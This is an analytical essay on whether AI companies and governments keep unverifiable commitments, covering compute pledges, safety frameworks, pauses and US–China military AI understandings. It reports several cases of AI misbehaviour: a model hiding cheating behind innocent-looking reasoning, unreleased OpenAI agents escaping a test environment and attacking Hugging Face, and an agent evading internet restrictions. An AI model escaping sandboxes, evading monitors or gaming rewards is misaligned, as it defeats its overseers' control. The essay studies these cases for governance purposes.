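Confidence-building measures and cartels can both make competitors more predictable to one another. Arms-control negotiators want this predictability, but competition authorities often want to prevent it. A company that doesn't know its rivals' plans has to prepare for a cheaper or better product. If it knows none is coming, it can raise prices or stop improving its own product.

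American and European law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and an exchange of future plans can be evidence of such an agreement. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over talks they had held with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler, which had revealed the talks, paid no fine. The companies had discussed the size of the tanks for AdBlue, an exhaust-cleaning fluid, and how far a car should travel between refills. They could have cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission objected that the talks had removed uncertainty about each company's future conduct.

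An agreement between rivals to slow down a dangerous technology would have a better purpose, but an investigator might think it looked similar. AI companies that wanted to agree on a pace of development would have to show that they were not simply protecting their profits.

The law also makes a voluntary code harder to enforce because, as King and Lenox point out, it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. This was one reason the chemical industry's association had so little power over its members.

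#### Disclosures that carry less risk

A company takes less legal risk if it decides on its own what to publish and makes the information available to everyone, because customers and investors can use it too. Public statements can still cause trouble. Fourteen container-shipping companies used to publish the price increases they intended to make, often weeks in advance. The European Commission was worried partly because the announcements didn't bind the companies. Customers could not rely on the figures, but competitors could see them and adjust their own prices. In 2016 the companies settled the Commission's investigation by promising to publish fuller prices and not to charge more than those prices.

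Technical and safety information is usually less sensitive than prices or launch dates. The Commission told the three carmakers that it had no concerns about some of their cooperation, including work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and on the quality of the fluid. The semiconductor roadmap was similarly safe to share because it described technical needs that the whole industry had in common.

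Companies can also ask a neutral body to collect their data and publish only totals or past figures. This reduces the legal risk but makes the disclosure less useful for building confidence, because a rival mainly wants to know what a particular company will do next.

Under a 1984 American law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if a competitor later wins an antitrust suit against them. The government publishes the participants' names and the venture's purpose, so the companies gain legal protection by disclosing a little about their research.

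## Have AI companies kept their word about their research?

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his warning that "we may totally fail at this goal", so the statement was a plan rather than a promise.

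### The automated intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence comes from the company's own records. By mid-August its research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The agents also succeeded at more of their tasks as the year went on.

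eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the running time shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that ran all night and produced nothing useful would still add to the total. The success rates are more informative, but OpenAI used another AI program to judge whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents succeed less often on those tasks, the published rates are too high.

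OpenAI also reported some unflattering results. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures might suggest. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have been tempted to leave these details out, so the post is somewhat more believable than a bare claim of success.

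A bigger problem is that Altman's 2025 post did not say what an intern would have to be able to do, so OpenAI could choose its test after seeing how its systems performed. This would be like registering a medical trial's primary outcome after seeing the results. OpenAI could avoid the same objection in 2028 if it published now the list of tasks that an automated researcher will have to complete.

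OpenAI's claim is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it. They can try its released models on research tasks, but they can't examine the tasks in its records or test its unreleased models. Measurements of the whole field are only indirect evidence. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Tests by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend. Neither result contradicts OpenAI, because an automated intern could save researchers time without making the next model arrive sooner.

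In a separate post that weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A competitor could not tell from the two posts whether OpenAI would race or slow down.

### A fifth of the computing power

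In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that amount. The team's computing power came instead from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter.

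One of them said that OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the fifth. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the promise could have meant any of these:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 |

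On the last reading, nobody could have called the promise broken before the summer of 2027. Even on the most generous reading, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the total started at 100 units and doubled every year, 20 units would be only 2.5 per cent of it three years later.

The team did not last long enough for these differences to matter. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team and folded its work into other research (Goldman 2024, citing Bloomberg). Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

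Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance, but they agreed with one another and with Leike. OpenAI almost certainly gave the team much less than most people would have expected from the promise. There is no good evidence that it planned this from the start. The shortfall became public after ten months because people who knew about it talked to reporters, so a competitor relying on OpenAI's own statements would have missed it.

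### Commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each had kept its promises. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team then settled the rest. Vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements. The average score was 53 per cent,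 with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company might guard its model weights well and still score low because it said nothing publicly. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security, but some signatories hardly develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits with eleven zeros, since no company scored above two-thirds.

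High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 had nothing to label because they made no systems that generate them. Every company described what its models could do, which companies do anyway to sell their products, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

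The study therefore can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The White House had not arranged any way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that in future companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, later joined by four others, made a more specific promise to publish frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable and what they would do if a model approached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest part, a commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

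Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* says that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly met every part of the commitment when the frameworks were due in February 2025. That December, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, still listed only twelve companies with published policies. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies.

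It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing. Such wording is a serious weakness in a statement that no one inspects because, as Stelling and colleagues conclude, it makes it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to know whether it has kept its commitments.

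The frameworks had a median score of 18 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practice already found among its competitors would score 54 per cent, so much of the vagueness is avoidable. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

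The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also considers companies' conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that four of them did not answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index's approach penalised companies that let customers adapt their models.

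Anthropic appears in all four studies, with very different results:

| Study | What it judged | Anthropic's result | Anthropic's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 80% | 2nd of 16 |
| Midas Project | Policies due under the Seoul commitments | B− | Highest grade |
| Stelling and colleagues | Wording of published frameworks | 34% | 1st of 12 |
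| Future of Life Institute | Safety policies and conduct | C+ | 1st of 9 |

The studies mostly agree on which company has documented its safety work best, but they disagree on how substantial that work is because they measured it against different standards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their dangers. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

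Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, so its rivals could adjust their expectations. But such a promise is most valuable when pausing would let a competitor get ahead, and the new policy makes an exception for that situation. Rivals now have less reason to rely on similar promises from Anthropic or anyone else.

One reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone, a less careful company might take the lead. The new policy may therefore be a more honest forecast of what Anthropic would do.

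The new condition is difficult to check, however, because whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on models its competitors use internally and have not released. Outsiders can't compare those models with Anthropic's, and Anthropic may not be able to do so reliably either.

The new policy also introduced regular risk reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are published plans for safety work. Outsiders can compare a roadmap with what Anthropic later publishes, much as researchers compare a medical trial with its registration. Anthropic presents the goals as public targets, not firm commitments, so missing one would not break a promise. The Future of Life Institute still urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing.

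### Training by mistake

Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering a difficult question. Developers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. If developers reward or penalise this reasoning during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that this happened with a model that was cheating on programming tasks.

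Many AI companies have said that they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on chains of thought. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, adds in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that multiple companies have reported training on them by accident. This could easily happen if software meant to score only a model's final answer was also given the reasoning that came before it.

These reports suggest error more than deceit. The companies volunteered information that outsiders could hardly have discovered and that made their own monitoring look less reliable. A company that had lied about its training would more likely have stayed silent. But outsiders hear only about accidents that a company notices and chooses to report, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it has kept its word.

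A company's response to such an accident is further evidence of whether it is honest. An honest company would quickly report the mistake, identify the affected models and correct the software. The same accident would be harder to excuse if it happened again and improved the model's test scores.

The wording of the intention also protects a dishonest company, which could admit to some training on chains of thought but claim that it was not "too much". A promise that no reward will depend on the chain of thought would be clearer, and an evaluator with access to the training code could check it.

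### What METR was able to ask

METR has come closer than most outsiders to seeing how AI companies work. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta questions about the risk of people losing control of the companies' AI systems. METR takes no payment from the companies but receives free access to their models.

Cotra, who ran the process, says that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions. It could ask about dangers it had already thought of, such as whether any models reasoned in "neuralese" (internal signals that people can't read) instead of in English. All four companies said they did not use designs that allowed this. METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although an open question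 like that might have revealed problems nobody had anticipated.

Staff at each company passed the answers up to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them. The companies could remove anything they chose from the published version. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. When the group could consult more colleagues, those colleagues raised many points it had missed.

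A friend of Cotra's compared the questionnaire to inspecting a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" METR also tried placing one employee inside a company for three weeks to look for weaknesses. He had to avoid revealing anything about this work in meetings with his own manager.

Cotra wants companies to be far more open, so she has a reason to emphasise these restrictions. But her account is credible, because she describes them from direct experience and they reflect poorly on METR's own report. The report is good evidence of what four companies were willing to tell a well-informed outsider. It is weaker evidence that they left out nothing important, because readers can't tell whether a deleted passage contained a trade secret or bad news.

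Cotra would prefer a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let outside researchers, including those at competing companies, see almost all AI research. Rivals would then have little need to take a company's word. She accepts that this would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

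OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, about four weeks after shutting down the service, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

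In July OpenAI stopped some of its training alone, which was more than its earlier statements had led others to expect. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute, both attached the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone could verify. But spending two weeks repairing its own security would have been a far smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than a long pause to let safety research catch up, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would accept a long pause.

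Much of OpenAI's research also continued during the pause. From 20 July to 6 August, the company kept running some training experiments on Astra, its newest model, and it says that most of the computing power for them went to testing security improvements. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and restricted the model further. In the training that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

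These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in that training, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A rival measuring the data centres' electricity use would probably not have noticed the drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new safety controls will naturally go to other research. A company can therefore keep a promise to pause work on one model without slowing its overall research much.

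Other pauses followed. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, and their use with tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

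Customers can see that a company has not released a model, but not whether its own staff are using it. The Institute for Progress warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public. That gap resembles the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Delaying a release may protect the public from a dangerous model, but it also delays when competitors can find out how far the company has got.

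### Promises to let outsiders in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting embedded evaluators follow its work. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies promised verification, but until the evaluators start work, these promises are no easier to check than a promise to pause.

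METR's experience suggests that evaluators who may ask open questions, read training records and publish without a company's permission could find out whether it has trained on chains of thought or is still using a model it has shelved. They will add much less if the company approves every question and can delete any answer. A company that published the evaluators' names, starting dates and access rights would give others an early chance to check whether it was keeping its word.

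On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

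An outside auditor would improve on the 2023 commitments, which let companies decide what evidence to publish. Outsiders will still need to know what the auditor is allowed to examine and whether anyone else will see the findings. If the six companies reported publicly after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggested, they would publish their first reports by the end of March 2027.

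## What have governments promised each other about military AI?

Since 2019, governments have made several promises to one another about how armed forces use and test AI, and how states tell each other about accidents. None of the promises described here commits a government to tell its rivals what military AI research it is doing. But they resemble unverified research disclosures in that no inspectors check them, so rivals have to decide how far to believe them.

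### Declarations open to every country

In 2019 the countries discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, adopted 11 guiding principles in Geneva. Puscas notes that the principles are not legally binding and apply only to that class of weapon. In February 2023 the US State Department proposed a broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued the final version that November. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

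Countries that endorse the declaration say that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, such as weapons. They also promise to review whether new systems are legal, test them throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The February draft had called for human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

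The declaration asks each country to release appropriate information about what it is doing, and each country decides what is appropriate. Outsiders can check whether a defence ministry has published a policy on testing, but not whether its engineers follow it. Many of the endorsing countries are American allies, which already had little to fear from American weapons.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI brought in China as well, at least to begin with:

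| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

The document from The Hague was very general. The one from Seoul was more detailed and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Fewer than half of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña endorsed the text, which affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged countries to share information about how they oversee those weapons. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. If he was right, Farrell and Rabin's argument implies that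 talk alone would not produce restraint.

The United States and China declined to endorse the A Coruña text, even though a government could have endorsed it and then ignored it without legal penalty. Their refusal suggests that they expected even a non-binding text to create problems for them, such as criticism at home or pressure to accept a treaty later.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's account included the same commitment, so neither side can easily claim that the other invented it.

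The sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a country could keep that promise and still let AI analyse satellite data for signs of an attack. News reports have sometimes made the promise sound broader. The Los Angeles Times, in an article published before President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

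What happens before a decision to launch nuclear weapons can matter as much as the decision itself. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had done Petrov's job and accepted the report, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision to launch, but they would have based it on false information. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government had gone further than the Lima statement by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

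Each country has good reason to believe the other's promise, since no leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, each side probably learned little from it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the promise was valuable because it showed the two governments "could actually do something on AI".

### A dialogue and an emergency channel

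Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but that it did not seem particularly interested. This changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

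They met again in Washington in September. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its account of the talks, China said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

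#### What a warning would need

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely reason to use the channel is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

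Triolo said each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a warning could come late. If the July attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese hospital instead, the US government could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

A government that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim that one of its AI systems had escaped, a problem that missile launch notices mostly avoid. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim may struggle to tell which has happened.

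The timing of the message would help. Suppose a country thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that a government responsible for an accident would report it before the victim noticed in 80 per cent of cases, while an attacker would do so in only 5 per cent, because the message would give the attack away. An early report then raises the chance that it was an accident to

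0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05) = 94 per cent

If the message comes only after the victim has complained, an attacker has little to lose by lying. Suppose every government responsible for an accident then says it was an accident, and 90 per cent of attackers say the same. Such a claim raises the chance that it was an accident only from 50 to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest the channel will build more confidence if companies have to report quickly. A government could also support its claim by explaining how to stop the agent, which an attacker would be reluctant to do.

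Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.

#### Exchanging test methods

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology governed by human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

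This would come closer to a research disclosure than anything the two governments had agreed to before. A country that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities reveals something about which abilities it expects or fears. But it would not have to say which models it was building, and its rival could not be sure it used the same tests on secret military systems.

### The Shenzhen understanding

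Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest statement of what they agreed about military AI comes from Bessent, who gave an interview to the American business channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces his remarks from a Reuters report. Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is different:

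| | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Both presidents agreed | Xi told Trump what both countries should do |
| Human role | People "always" involved in military decisions made by AI | AI "remains under human control" |
| Scope | Military decisions, with a ban on autonomy in "major military actions" | Security risks from AI in general |

The Romanian news site HotNews.ro quotes Xi similarly in *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* ("Xi's message after the meeting with Trump"), and adds that he wanted more communication and coordination. Neither quotation mentions weapons. Both fit Bessent's account, because AI under human control would presumably include military AI, but they do not confirm that Xi accepted a specific military commitment.

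Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he was in a good position to know what the two presidents had said, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. On a smaller matter, American officials had already claimed more agreement than China confirmed. In September the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to Trump's use of the term.

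Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. At one point he said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing between two trucks. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. An army could satisfy the second version by having a general approve an offensive and letting AI choose every target in it.

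Trump described the understanding in even looser terms. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* ("Trump revealed what he discussed with Xi Jinping in private"). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

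The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text could settle whether China accepts Bessent's version and what counts as a major operation.

### Why human involvement is hard to observe

The same weapon can often operate with or without a person's approval. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, can wait for an operator's decision or fire automatically. The launcher, radar and missile are the same in both settings, so a satellite photograph would not show which the crew had chosen. In newer weapons the difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change after an inspector had left. An overnight update could let thousands of drones fire without human approval, and the army's enemy, unlike Britain watching German shipyards, might find out only in battle.

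Fighting provides some evidence of whether drones choose their own targets. If a drone keeps finding and hitting moving vehicles after defenders jam its radio link, it is probably choosing them itself. But before launch, a person may have approved attacks on any vehicle in that area, and some governments would call that human involvement. A state could also keep its drones under close control in peacetime and save the autonomous setting for a major war.

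Governments don't agree on how much human involvement is enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but didn't require a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, China listed features that would make such a weapon unacceptable. They included a complete absence of human control while the weapon carries out its task and no means of stopping it once it has started, so a weapon that can be switched off might be acceptable.

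A person can also be involved without having much influence. If five operators have to approve 600 targets in an hour, each has 30 seconds per target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds checking a target that an AI system called Lavender had marked. The Israeli army disputed this, describing the system as a database and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. A foreign government would have even less chance than these journalists of finding out how carefully an operator had checked a target.

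Some promises about human involvement are believable anyway, because the state that makes them would want to keep them. A president who lets AI launch a major operation gives up power and may start a war by accident. Governments have more reason to remove human approval in smaller engagements, where a drone that waits for it may lose to one that doesn't. Bessent's narrower wording leaves those engagements out, so it covers the decisions that governments are least likely to hand to AI.

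### Measures that experts have proposed

The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published a list of possible confidence-building measures for military AI in 2021. They suggested talks between armed forces, more openness about testing, keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, and strict human control over the launch of nuclear weapons. They also proposed rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships.

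They also suggested marking each vehicle to show how autonomous it is. This addresses the difficulty of seeing whether a person is in control, but a marking is an unverified statement. A navy might still mark its vessels honestly in peacetime, so that other crews don't mistake a robot's odd manoeuvre for a threat. It would have less reason to do so in wartime.

In August 2023 Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI had held with the University of California, Berkeley. Participants identified six measures for large AI models:

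- hotlines for use in a crisis
- sharing information about incidents
- published descriptions of what a model can do and how its makers tested it
- watermarks and other ways to show where content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to make models misbehave
- sharing data and tests

They pointed out that private companies develop most of these models, so governments cannot carry out all the measures alone. The named contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but nobody from a Chinese institution, although some participants chose to remain anonymous. The list of measures is therefore better evidence of what American companies and researchers considered practical than of what China would accept.

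The Lima statement resembles Horowitz and Scharre's nuclear proposal, and the September agreement combines the first two ideas from the Berkeley workshop. The measures governments have adopted so far reveal very little about their laboratories.

#### What governments thought of the options

UNIDIR, the UN research institute where Puscas works, asked a group of governments about such measures at a workshop in May 2024. Delegates from every UN regional group scored 16 options twice, from 1 to 4, for how politically acceptable they were and how much good they would do. These are ten of the average scores:

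| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Discuss scenarios that could escalate, between armed forces | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay for training in legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
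| Publish how one's own legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create an international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates thought that agreeing principles for the riskiest uses would do the most good, but they found several less demanding measures more acceptable. Puscas suggests that they hesitated because this option implied a politically binding document. They rated talks between armed forces highly for both usefulness and acceptability, and these required no commitment beyond talking. Delegates were also somewhat more willing to fund training in legal reviews than to publish information about their own reviews.

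Puscas warns that the scores represent only the governments that took part and that a larger group might have answered differently. Gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 between options mean little. The low scores for new institutions may also reflect the burden on small delegations, which already have many meetings to attend. Delegates scored the options anonymously in a closed workshop, which gave them some freedom to be frank, but a score of 4 did not commit them to anything.

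None of the options involved states disclosing their research programmes. National strategies came closest and were the most acceptable option. Puscas says these strategies can reassure others about a country's principles, but don't by themselves build trust between adversaries or explain how a country would handle an incident.

Governments also disagree about what confidence-building measures (CBMs) are for. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, many countries, including Pakistan, have insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty. Russia has supported CBMs without linking them to one. A country that expects to build the most advanced weapons may favor CBMs because they don't restrict those weapons, and its rivals may distrust CBMs for the same reason.

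### Why both governments are cautious

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The delegation quickly turned to American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Sullivan said Chinese officials "naturally" regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

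The suspicion was understandable, because the United States was proposing talks about the dangers of AI while restricting the chips China needed to develop it. A government that only wanted to hold China back might have made the same proposal, so China could not tell from the proposal alone whether American concern was sincere. An American offer to give something up, even something small, would have been better evidence.

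China remains suspicious. Washington announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese officials may also worry that an honest account of their research would show the United States which further restrictions would hurt most. This is a version of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which the information a state would use to prove its restraint also reveals its weaknesses.

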